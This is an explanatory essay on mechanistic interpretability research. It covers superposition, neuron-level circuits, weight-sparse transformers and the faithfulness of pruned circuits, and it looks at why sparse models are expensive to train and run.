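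Theory can't settle how many features a trained model uses either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can store exponentially many features in a form that a linear readout can access. That capacity is so large that knowing it barely narrows the range of how many features a trained model might use.

The autoencoders' results can also look better than they are. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and concludes that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. That conclusion may be too cautious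 for tokens, whose directions certainly overlap, but it seems fair for the features inside a model.

### Small circuits made of ordinary neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because researchers thought neurons were useless for explaining a model. If each feature were spread over thousands of neurons, even a simple behaviour would involve a large part of the network. Arora and colleagues tested whether this happens in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

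The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Arora and colleagues estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. A good circuit preserves the preference on its own, and removing it destroys the preference.

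About 200 neurons did almost perfectly on both tests, counting a neuron separately for each position in the sentence. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier studies had found neurons to be much worse. Arora and colleagues attribute this mainly to those studies' use of the MLP layer's output, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits there need about 100 times as many units. A better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the rest of the gap.

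Some individual neurons had a clear role. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons for this question, including small groups related to Texas and to naming a capital. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

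These results don't show that the neurons are single-purpose. In the toy network that computed 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons, each function also used only five to seven neurons, yet every neuron served at least ten functions. The 200 neurons used for verb agreement could likewise take part in many other tasks, which studying one behaviour at a time wouldn't reveal.

The connections between neurons are also much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to recover a little over 80 per cent of the model's preference for the correct verb. They say that even a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

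### Memorised facts

Some interpretability researchers argue that language models depend on superposition because they store so many facts. A language model can complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and it stores many other facts about him and about other people called Michael. The residual stream can't carry all of these facts whenever the name appears, so the model has to look up the relevant one. To do so, it must detect that "Michael", "Jordan" and a question about sport are all present, which is a logical AND. If the model stores more facts than it has MLP neurons, it seems to compute more ANDs than it has neurons.

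The weak step is the assumption that every fact needs its own AND. In the handcrafted network for famous names, two neurons could recognise any number of people, because the network computed only one function of all the names. A language model has to give different answers to different questions, so it can't rely entirely on tricks like this. But facts with a common pattern could share a computation, so the number of facts is only a loose guide to the number of ANDs.

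*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) starts from the observation that the number of facts language models store grows with their parameters as fast as information theory allows. Storing one answer chosen from 50,000 tokens takes about 16 bits. A dense MLP layer with 1,000 channels and 4,000 neurons has 8 million weights into and out of its neurons. At only one bit per weight, it could store about 500,000 answers, or 125 per neuron. With one neuron per fact, it would store 4,000, using 2,000 weights for each 16-bit answer.

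So a dense layer that stores facts anywhere near the optimal rate almost certainly shares neurons between facts. But single-purpose neurons are wasteful here because each one has 2,000 weights. A neuron with only a few nonzero weights could store one fact without wasting so many, as with the lists of ANDs. The memorisation argument is therefore strong evidence about dense layers of fixed width, but much weaker evidence about networks that can have more neurons with fewer connections.

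*MLPs are Hebbians* also gives an explicit method for building MLP layers that store facts at the optimal rate and work inside a transformer. These layers need 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than earlier designs to store the same number of facts. This shows that storage this efficient is possible, but trained models may do it in another way.

There is little direct evidence from trained models. Shi and colleagues describe a study of the Pythia models by Gurnee and colleagues, which found that some early neurons responded to a particular compound word but not to other word pairs containing one of its parts. These neurons also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the sum of three neurons' activations separated it almost perfectly from the other combinations in the data. This is what we would expect if the neurons compute ANDs in superposition. But Gurnee and colleagues didn't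 try to show that there were more features than neurons, and the neurons may have been responding to simpler features that the compound combines.

The same study found neurons with narrower roles in the middle layers, such as one that detects French text. Removing this neuron from a model with 70 million parameters raised the loss by 8 per cent, but removing a French neuron from a model with 6.9 billion parameters raised it by only 0.2 per cent. A neuron that detects a feature well may therefore contribute little to how the model uses that feature.

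### Untangling the weights of a small transformer

The most detailed measurement of sharing in a trained language model is of its connections, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* by Turner, Wu and Batson. The model is a one-layer transformer with 1,024 MLP neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights.

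Neurons tend to be polysemantic, so Turner and colleagues replaced them with the 4,096 features of a transcoder. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using only a few active features at a time. The virtual weights are the direct connections among these features, the tokens, the positions in the text and the output scores.

Turner and colleagues rated these weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much removing it changes the model's predicted probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much removing it increases the average loss. A weight with negative helpfulness is harmful, because the model predicts better without it. Estimating effectiveness takes fairly little compute, and they did it for all 331 million weights. Helpfulness takes a lot of compute to measure, so they measured it only for selected examples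 and a random sample.

The large weight from "IN" to "utions" shows how a harmful weight can remain after training. In "ACETYLCHOLIN", the last token is "IN" and the correct next token is "E". The direct path from the current token, the attention heads and the MLP layer all contribute to the next-token scores. None of these three routes scores "E" highest, but "E" is the only token that all three score fairly high. The direct path's support for "utions" has little effect because the other routes cancel it. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the strongest weights from "IN", so training does little to remove it.

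Across the model, many large weights were useless and some small ones were important. For a feature that detects Chinese text, the largest weights were also the helpful ones, but for a feature that detects the ends of French words, the largest weights led to Arabic characters. A weight's effectiveness was a better guide than its size to whether it helped. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful ones, and the strongest helpful weight of each type was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the random sample of 7,765 weights, the helpful effects added up to about 13 times the harmful ones. Interference is therefore common in this model but does limited damage.

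Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights and measured the increase in loss in nats. An increase of 0.01 nats means the model typically assigns about 1 per cent less probability to the correct token. The table compares the number of remaining weights with the size of the original model. The two rows on helpfulness are estimates from the random sample.

| Virtual weights kept | Number | Multiple of the original parameters | Result |
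|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 63 | Loss rises by 0.0001 nats |
| 30% | 99 million | 34 | Loss rises by 0.01 nats |
| 15% | 50 million | 17 | Loss rises by 0.07 nats |
| 13.6%, the most helpful | 45 million | 16 | Keeps an estimated 99% of total helpfulness |
| 2.43%, the most helpful | 8 million | 3 | Keeps an estimated 90% of total helpfulness |
| 1% | 3.3 million | 1 | Predictions are much worse |

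An untangled version of this model would thus need roughly three to 17 times as many weights as the original, depending on how much performance we are willing to lose. The lower figure is less certain because it depends on about 190 weights in the sample and assumes that the effects of removing many weights are additive. On the same assumption, the 10 per cent of helpfulness lost at the lower figure amounts to about 0.6 nats, although removing all the harmful weights would recover most of that.

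The untangled version needs more width and more nonzero weights than the original model, unlike in the toy tasks, where single-purpose neurons needed more width but fewer nonzero weights. When Turner and colleagues reduced the untangled version to about as many weights as the original model has parameters, it performed much worse, so sharing does seem to save weights in this model.

However, they pruned a finished model whose training had never encouraged sparse virtual weights, and they did not retrain the remaining weights. The model had also trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling at the end. We can't infer from this experiment how well a model of the same size would perform if its connections were sparse from the start.

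A fully single-purpose version may need even more weights than this count. Some of the transcoder's features were polysemantic, and the four attention heads probably were too. The transcoder also doesn't reproduce the MLP layer exactly, so Turner and colleagues added a correction for its errors, which isn't included in the count.

Turner and colleagues put more emphasis on the opposite possibility, that a better choice of units would make the model much sparser. Suppose that any of 1,000 French word endings can precede any of 1,000 French word beginnings. Connecting each ending directly to each beginning takes a million weights. With one extra unit for "a French word has just ended", 2,000 weights are enough. Many of the 331 million virtual weights may repeat simple patterns like this, in which case an untangled model could be far smaller than the table suggests. They suspect that such units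 exist but haven't found them.

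## Do sparse weights keep superposition while simplifying circuits?

Turner and colleagues removed connections only after training. The main evidence for the sparse-weights reply comes from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who instead trained models to have mostly zero weights and published the results in November 2025.

The reply is that when most weights are zero, a layer can still represent more features than it has dimensions, and the circuit for each behaviour becomes small enough for a person to follow.

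Gao and colleagues argue only that sparse weights simplify circuits. They made the weights sparse to reduce superposition, because a neuron that can read from and write to only a few channels has little opportunity to spread a concept over many of them. The claim that superposition survives therefore needs separate evidence.

### Training with most weights at zero

The models are small transformers similar to GPT-2, mostly with eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code they had generated with versions of GPT-4. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again only if a single update made it larger than the smallest weight kept. The matrices started dense, and the number of nonzero weights fell gradually, usually over the first half of training.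 In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

They also imposed mild activation sparsity. At many points in the network, they kept only the quarter of the activations with the largest magnitudes and set the rest to zero. This limit applied to what each layer read from and wrote to the residual stream, but not to the stream itself.

One part of the model remained dense, a table with a score for every pair of adjacent tokens. The model adds these scores to its predictions so that the sparse weights don't have to encode which token usually follows which. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each one has an obvious meaning.

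### A circuit with nine connections

To measure how simple the circuits were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it. They divided the model into nodes, each of which is a neuron, an attention channel, or one layer's read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

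A trainable mask determined which nodes to keep, and training balanced the loss on the task against the number of nodes. Mean ablation, which Arora and colleagues also used, set all the other nodes to their average activations. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the correct token.

Gao and colleagues found that, at equal pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense one. The few nodes in the sparse model's circuit were enough to perform the task. They were also necessary, because performance collapsed when the researchers removed them and left the rest of the model intact.

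The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. It relies on an attention head, in which each token produces a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and copies values from the tokens that match best. The circuit works as follows:

1. The first MLP layer writes to two residual channels at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
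2. A later attention head uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the query is always positive. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
4. A positive result favours a closing double mark, and a negative one favours a single mark.

Gao and colleagues checked the third step by holding the query constant across the training data. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's query-key channel.

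The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that someone could find such a circuit just by following the weights. But the other 32 edges may connect these components to other behaviours.

A second circuit, which determines how many brackets close a list, allowed a stronger test. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If this is how the model counts, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. A stray open bracket in an earlier comment also caused the opposite mistake, as expected from the circuit.

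That circuit is more complicated than it looks in a diagram. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out further attention channels and MLP neurons with another 1,217. They also rescaled two nodes by hand to compensate for parts they had removed as redundant. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, because it can make one node stand in for several that do different things. Here, they found that the removed parts mostly repeated a signal that was already present.

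### Few connections can still mean several features

Sparse weights don't force a neuron to be single-purpose. Suppose four neurons have to carry six features, A to F, and each feature connects to two of the neurons with a weight of 1. Four neurons form six different pairs, so every feature can have its own pair, and each neuron then carries three features.

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
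|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Half of the input weights are zero, but every neuron responds to three features. A later neuron can recover A by adding the first two activations, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. The result is 1 if only A is present and 0 if only one of the other features is present. If A and F are both present, all four neurons are active and all six features seem to be present, which is the usual interference between features that occur together.

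The same design works with much sparser weights. With 1,000 neurons there are 499,500 pairs, so 5,000 features can each have a different pair. This takes 10,000 nonzero input weights out of 5 million, or one in 500. Each neuron serves ten features on average. If two features are present at once, the chance that any third feature falsely appears to be present is only about 4 per cent.

Both claims in the reply are true of this network. It has five times as many features as neurons, yet each feature's path has only four edges, two into the shared neurons and two out. A feature with its own neuron would still need half as many, two edges, which is consistent with the counts for the other toy tasks.

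However, someone who started from a single neuron would find ten unrelated features connected to it. A later component that read only one of a feature's two neurons would also respond to nine other features. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* shows that sparse weights imply sparse interactions between features, but that guarantee doesn't apply here because the neurons aren't the features.

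### How much superposition remained

Superposition seems to have decreased in the trained models. Gao and colleagues used kurtosis to measure the sparsity of the residual activations and found that kurtosis rose as the weights became sparser, even though training did not directly require a sparse residual stream. If each channel were a sum of many features that are often active, its values would be close to a normal distribution, with a kurtosis of about 3.

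Kurtosis can't prove that a channel serves one feature, because a channel shared by ten features, each present one time in 1,000, would still be near zero about 99 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues also looked at what activates nodes in the quote circuit, which is more informative, and found that some had the same meaning throughout the training data and others didn't. The clearest example, which they say they selected for its clarity, is a node that is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere.

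Whether even this node is single-purpose depends on how we count features. It could represent one feature, the type of quotation mark, or two features with opposite signs. If we count two, they share the node as the opposite pairs do in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, with almost no interference because they practically never occur together.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between it and an existing dense model. They changed one channel in the sparse model, which recorded the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark when it had opened with a double one. A similar experiment with a channel for lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except" had a weaker effect. These results suggest that a dense model can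 contain the same feature as a sparse one, but along a direction spread across many channels.

Gao and colleagues report that concepts were still often spread over several nodes that also did other things, especially in circuits for harder tasks. This happened much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition within small groups of nodes may be fundamentally advantageous, or that the models may have been too narrow. The models' layers had thousands of units, while large sparse autoencoders have millions.

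The two explanations have different implications for whether superposition is necessary. If the models were too narrow, the remaining sharing should disappear as width increases with the number of nonzero weights fixed. If sharing has an advantage of its own, some should remain at any width. Gao and colleagues didn't test which of these happens.

Fewer nonzero weights didn't make the nodes simpler in every respect either. Gao and colleagues tested whether nodes worked as on-off signals by allowing each node in a circuit only two values. More circuits still worked after this change when the model had more parameters in total, but fewer did when it had fewer nonzero weights. Although the results were noisy, sparser circuits seem to use the strength of a signal more. For example, the channel that counts brackets has different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

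The results therefore support a version of the reply in which sparse weights reduce superposition and confine most of what remains to small groups of nodes. They don't show that a trained model can keep as much superposition as a dense one and still have simple circuits. The example with paired neurons shows only that such a network is possible. Gao and colleagues also didn't count the features in their models, so it is unclear whether the features still outnumbered the dimensions.

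### Does the circuit match the model?

The evidence for simpler circuits depends on the pruning method. A circuit is faithful if it does a task in the same way as the complete model. But pruning searches through thousands of nodes, and it can find a set that gets the right answers in a different way. Choosing nodes is a kind of training, since earlier researchers had found that they could make image networks with random weights perform well just by choosing which parts to keep.

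Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment and found evidence of this problem. He trained two-layer transformers on simple stories and pruned them on three English tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- choosing "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence
- deciding whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark

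The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The models had between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights, so they weren't exactly equal in size.

Drori then tested whether the circuits were faithful. He first turned the pronoun task into nonsense by making the correct next word "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of over 95 per cent. A circuit for the real task needed only about ten nodes, so circuit size is somewhat informative, but 30 nodes is still very few for a behaviour the model doesn't have.

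He also compared what the attention heads did before and after pruning. In the complete model, one head attended strongly from the end of the sentence to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still gave the right answer because its remaining value nodes responded strongly only to names, so averaging over the sentence picked up little else. It therefore omitted the step in which the complete model finds the name.

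Pruning also changed the meaning of individual nodes. One node was positive for male names in the complete model but negative for female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Labels based on the pruned circuit would therefore describe these nodes incorrectly in the complete model.

The last test used sentences outside the pruning data. Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to Leo. In these sentences, matching the gender of the first name gives the same answer as choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Only matching the first name works when both names have the same gender.

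The complete model chose the correct pronoun 89 per cent of the time with names of different genders and 81 per cent with names of the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits had the wrong rule, because they gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender. Different random starts also led to circuits that behaved very differently on new sentences.

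Part of the explanation is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it. Suppose the stream in the complete model has a typical size of 10, and 20 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the correct answer. After rescaling, their combined contribution is 2/10, or 0.2. If pruning keeps two of these nodes and reduces the stream's typical size to 1, their contribution is 0.2/1, so the two nodes seem to contribute as much as all 20 did.

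When Drori fixed the normalisation scale at its value in the complete model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to names of the same gender in a model with 3,072 channels but worse in one with 1,024, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

In an important departure from the original method, Drori set the removed nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. He later wrote that using averages might have been more faithful, although the circuit for matching a pronoun would then have had about 100 nodes. A commenter under Drori's post, who apparently worked on the original study, was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits and reported that they had generally led to larger ones in the original experiments. The commenter also called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp".

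Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits weren't fully faithful. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other inputs, which preserves its normal variation. They found this test much harder to pass than mean ablation, but they argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. Drori's results weaken that argument, at least for the version with zeros. The bracket circuit provides better evidence, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict mistakes that the full model also made.

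Another comment under the post proposes a harder test. After the search has chosen the nodes to keep, an adversary looks for the combination of other nodes whose removal hurts performance most. A circuit that depends on removing exactly the right set of nodes would fail.

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed but that his results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues used this algorithm on both kinds of model, and it could find misleading circuits in either, so the sixteenfold difference could remain with a better algorithm. But a sparse model is typically much wider than a dense model of the same quality, so the algorithm has many more sets of nodes to choose from. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with a faithful method to know how much of the difference is real.

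### Fewer weights but as many parts

Counting edges creates another problem, since a circuit may have fewer edges simply because the model has fewer weights. If 100 channels connect to 100 neurons, there are 10,000 edges, and removing 90 per cent at random leaves 1,000. Any circuit that uses all the nodes then has a tenth of the edges, but a reader still has to understand 200 nodes.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found this in image models. He removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from trained vision transformers, then trained them further to recover accuracy. For each of 100 object classes, he then searched for a circuit that could decide whether the model would assign an image to that class.

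Zhang designed the search to guard against the problems Drori had found. He required each circuit to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes, and limited how much normalisation could amplify the remaining nodes. He also compared circuits that reproduced their models equally well. The table gives the results for models he retrained on labelled images. In the table, the shared core is the set of nodes that appear in at least 90 per cent of a model's circuits.

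| | Dense | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in a circuit, compared with dense | 1 | about 1/3 | about 1/9 |
| Nodes in a circuit, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Shared core, divided by circuit size | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.197 |

The circuits had far fewer weights but slightly more nodes, and they shared at least as many nodes with each other. Without the limit on normalisation, circuits in the pruned models could look smaller, so this safeguard affected the conclusion.

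Zhang also tested whether the circuits contained the weights the model depended on. He removed 70 per cent of the weights without retraining, then restored only those inside the dense model's circuit for one class. This reversed 93 per cent of the damage to the classes overall, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42 per cent. So a search with better safeguards can find meaningful circuits, although they are much larger than those in the small language models.

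These results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues, whose models had sparse weights during training. Zhang suggests that such training can organise a computation around the few available connections, whereas pruning a trained model removes weights from a computation that is already tangled. Drori counted nodes rather than edges and still found smaller circuits in most of his comparisons, which fits this explanation. But his counts came from the pruning method he criticised, and Zhang's models processed images and were less sparse. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this explanation more directly.

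### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid misleading circuits is to study a model without choosing a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters. The tests used one sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and the smallest Pythia model, which is dense.

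Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions most, and gave those places to another language model. That model wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". They then tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and again by restoring it only where the rule didn't.

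Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.0002, the rule recovers 80 per cent of the effect. If restoring it only everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0008, those places account for 20 per cent. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. To pass, a rule needed a score of at least 0.75 and could apply to no more than half of the text, a limit that excluded rules that score well only because they are broad.

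The strictest test required the average score to be reliably high over ten new text samples. The table shows what share of the nonzero weights in the MLP layers passed.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

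Other summaries of this research give different figures. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an earlier conference abstract, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which match the results of the test on one new sample. The later paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which doesn't match any column. Changing the language model that wrote the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

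Sparse models do much better than dense models on the strictest test, and this advantage doesn't depend on finding a circuit for a chosen task. Part of it comes from how much individual weights affect the loss. Some weights in the sparse models had large effects, and about a quarter of those passed the test. The dense models had hardly any such weights, and small effects are hard to distinguish from noise, so their low pass rates may partly reflect the difficulty of measuring a contribution spread over many weights.

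Most nonzero weights failed the strictest test even in the sparse models. Some probably have a clear role that a short rule about nearby tokens can't express. For one weight in the quote circuit, the best rule scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token, but 0.83 when it could also use the previous eight. This method couldn't handle rules about meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

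A passing score also shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes. A neuron with several interpretable weights can still have several roles. In Gao and colleagues' model, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights mattered for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, so the neuron combines several narrow signals into a broader one.

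A neuron in Drori's sparse model was more mixed. It responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered" and has 86 nonzero input weights, of which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six increased its activation for verbs of speech. Four reduced it for other verbs, such as "thought" and "could", which helps the neuron distinguish verbs of speech from similar words. But seven responded to commas and full stops, and three to narrower patterns such as the word "as". We could call the neuron single-purpose if those ten weights also help it detect speech, but a rule about when each weight matters isn't enough to determine whether they do.

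## Why are sparse-weight models so expensive?

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models, which have simpler circuits, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of similar capability. They list several causes but don't measure how much each one contributes. The breakdown matters for the argument about superposition because time spent multiplying by zero is a hardware problem, while a loss of capacity from less sharing would support the claim that single-purpose components need more compute.

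### Multiplying by zero

A layer with one nonzero weight in 1,000 needs only a thousandth as many multiplications as a dense layer of the same shape. But Gao and colleagues mostly trained without software that skips the zeros, so their hardware also did 999 multiplications by zero for each one that was needed.

Skipping the zero weights is hard on a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training. Most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity is in units called Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of a matrix at once. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the positions are irregular, a block of 128 by 256 entries contains about 33 nonzero weights. Almost no block is empty, so the GPU can't skip any.

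A GPU also has general-purpose cores that can handle one weight at a time, but they are much slower. Gao and colleagues report that Nvidia's H100 can perform about 60 trillion operations per second outside the Tensor Cores and 989 trillion inside them. At those speeds, the general-purpose cores should be the better choice once fewer than 6 per cent of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the share had to be below 1 per cent.

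If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, perfect software for the slower cores could run a layer about 60 times as fast as dense multiplication does, which would remove most of the waste. But a dense layer with the same number of nonzero weights would still run about 16 times as fast as the sparse layer, because it could use the Tensor Cores.

Gao and colleagues argue that no chip could close this gap completely. A chip for dense matrices moves numbers through a fixed grid, while a chip for irregular sparse matrices needs wiring that can send any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space. They don't estimate how much of the gap would remain on a chip designed for sparse weights.

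### Training uses the zeros too

During training, each layer requires three matrix multiplications of similar size. One computes the layer's outputs, one passes the error signal back to earlier layers, and one computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with each weight. The first two use the sparse weight matrix. The third multiplies two dense matrices, the layer's inputs and its error signals, so training would be only about three times as fast even if the first two took no time.

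The training method needs gradients for the zeros to decide which missing connections should return.

The optimiser, Adam, increases memory use by storing two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. If the weight, its gradient and the two averages take four bytes each, a model with 10 million nonzero weights among 10 billion needs 160 gigabytes, while a dense model with 10 million weights needs 160 megabytes. Gao and colleagues tried keeping the averages only for the most important weights, but this made training noticeably worse. They suggest using a simpler optimiser, or waiting many steps between each round of working out which connections to swap.

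Removing the weights gradually also adds to the training compute. If the number of nonzero weights falls steadily to almost none over the first half of training, about a quarter of the weights are nonzero on average. Hardware that skipped every zero would then reduce the training compute only fourfold, and by less for the largest and sparsest models, whose weights were removed over 80 per cent of training. This extra compute may be avoidable, since Gao and colleagues found that removing weights rapidly in the first few steps led to a similar final loss.

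These sources of extra training compute can't explain why the finished models take so much compute to run. The cause must be the hardware, or that the models achieve too little with their weights.

### Dead neurons and poorly chosen connections

A dead neuron is one that practically never activates, so it takes up compute and contributes nothing. Gao and colleagues report many dead neurons but don't give a number. They tried to prevent dead neurons by leaving every neuron at least four nonzero weights. This raised the loss, and they suspect it kept some useless neurons alive.

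Dead neurons would have to be extremely common to explain much of a hundredfold penalty, because even if 90 per cent were dead, the waste would be only tenfold. The closest available measurement comes from *Sparse Transformer*, in which Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models with dense weights but let only a few neurons per layer be active at once. In their most extreme model, which had 16,384 neurons per layer and used eight at a time, 22.9 per cent of the neurons were dead, even though training regularly reset inactive neurons to random weights. Weight-sparse models may well have more dead neurons, but nobody seems to have published the figure.

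The choice of connections could matter more. Jermyn and colleagues found that dense layers did better than layers with randomly removed connections at the same compute, so a few nonzero weights in the wrong places help little. Gao and colleagues believe that their simple method doesn't explore the possible choices efficiently. At every level of sparsity, it had a slightly lower loss than an older method that learns which weights to keep by penalizing their number, but it could still be far from the best choice.

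A sparse model's loss also depends on when pruning (removing weights) starts. *The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) varied the starting point while training language models. In seven of eight settings, the loss was lowest when pruning began a quarter of the way through training, and higher when it began immediately or halfway through.

A poor choice of connections is hard to distinguish from a real shortage of capacity, because both raise the loss for a given number of nonzero weights. To tell them apart, we would need to know the best possible choice of connections, which we have no practical way to find for a network of this size.

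### The capability-interpretability frontier

Gao and colleagues plot each model's capability, measured by its loss on the training data, against its interpretability, measured by the average number of edges in its circuits for 20 tasks. The frontier consists of the models for which no other model is better on both measures. The edge count is only as reliable as the pruning method that finds the circuits.

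If the total size stays fixed and more of the weights become zero, the circuits get smaller but the loss rises. This moves a model along the frontier, trading capability for interpretability. If the model gets wider while the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, the loss falls and the circuits get smaller, so the whole frontier moves. Training on more text also reduced the loss, but it generally made the circuits larger.

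Extra width helps interpretability because it spreads the same number of connections over more neurons. Suppose a layer connects 1,000 channels to 4,000 neurons with 40,000 nonzero weights, or ten per neuron on average. If the numbers of channels and neurons double but the number of nonzero weights stays the same, the average falls to five.

Widening a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed helps capability because there are more places to put each weight. The wider network can compute anything the narrower one can by leaving the new neurons unused. Gao and colleagues estimate that specifying the positions of *L*₀ nonzero weights among *N* possible ones takes roughly *L*₀ log *N* bits. For example, choosing positions for one million weights takes about 4.7 bits per weight if there are 10 million positions, and about 11.4 bits if there are a billion. The wider network can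 therefore store more information in its pattern of connections, as the single-purpose design for arbitrary lists of ANDs did. Not all of this information is useful, because reordering the neurons changes the pattern without changing what the network computes.

Adding capability this way soon takes a lot of compute. Each tenfold increase in the number of positions adds only about 3.3 bits per nonzero weight, but hardware that processes every zero has to do ten times as much work.

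### Why the models have stayed small

Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 ICML abstract. They don't identify a single cause, but the computation that wide models require is probably a large part of the problem.

A more capable model needs more nonzero weights. If the number of layers and the number of connections per neuron stay the same, ten times as many nonzero weights require ten times the width. The matrices then have 100 times as many entries, because both dimensions grow tenfold. A model with 10 million nonzero weights among 10 billion entries would grow to one with 100 million among a trillion. At 16 bytes per entry, training the larger model would need 16 terabytes of memory for the weights, gradients and averages.

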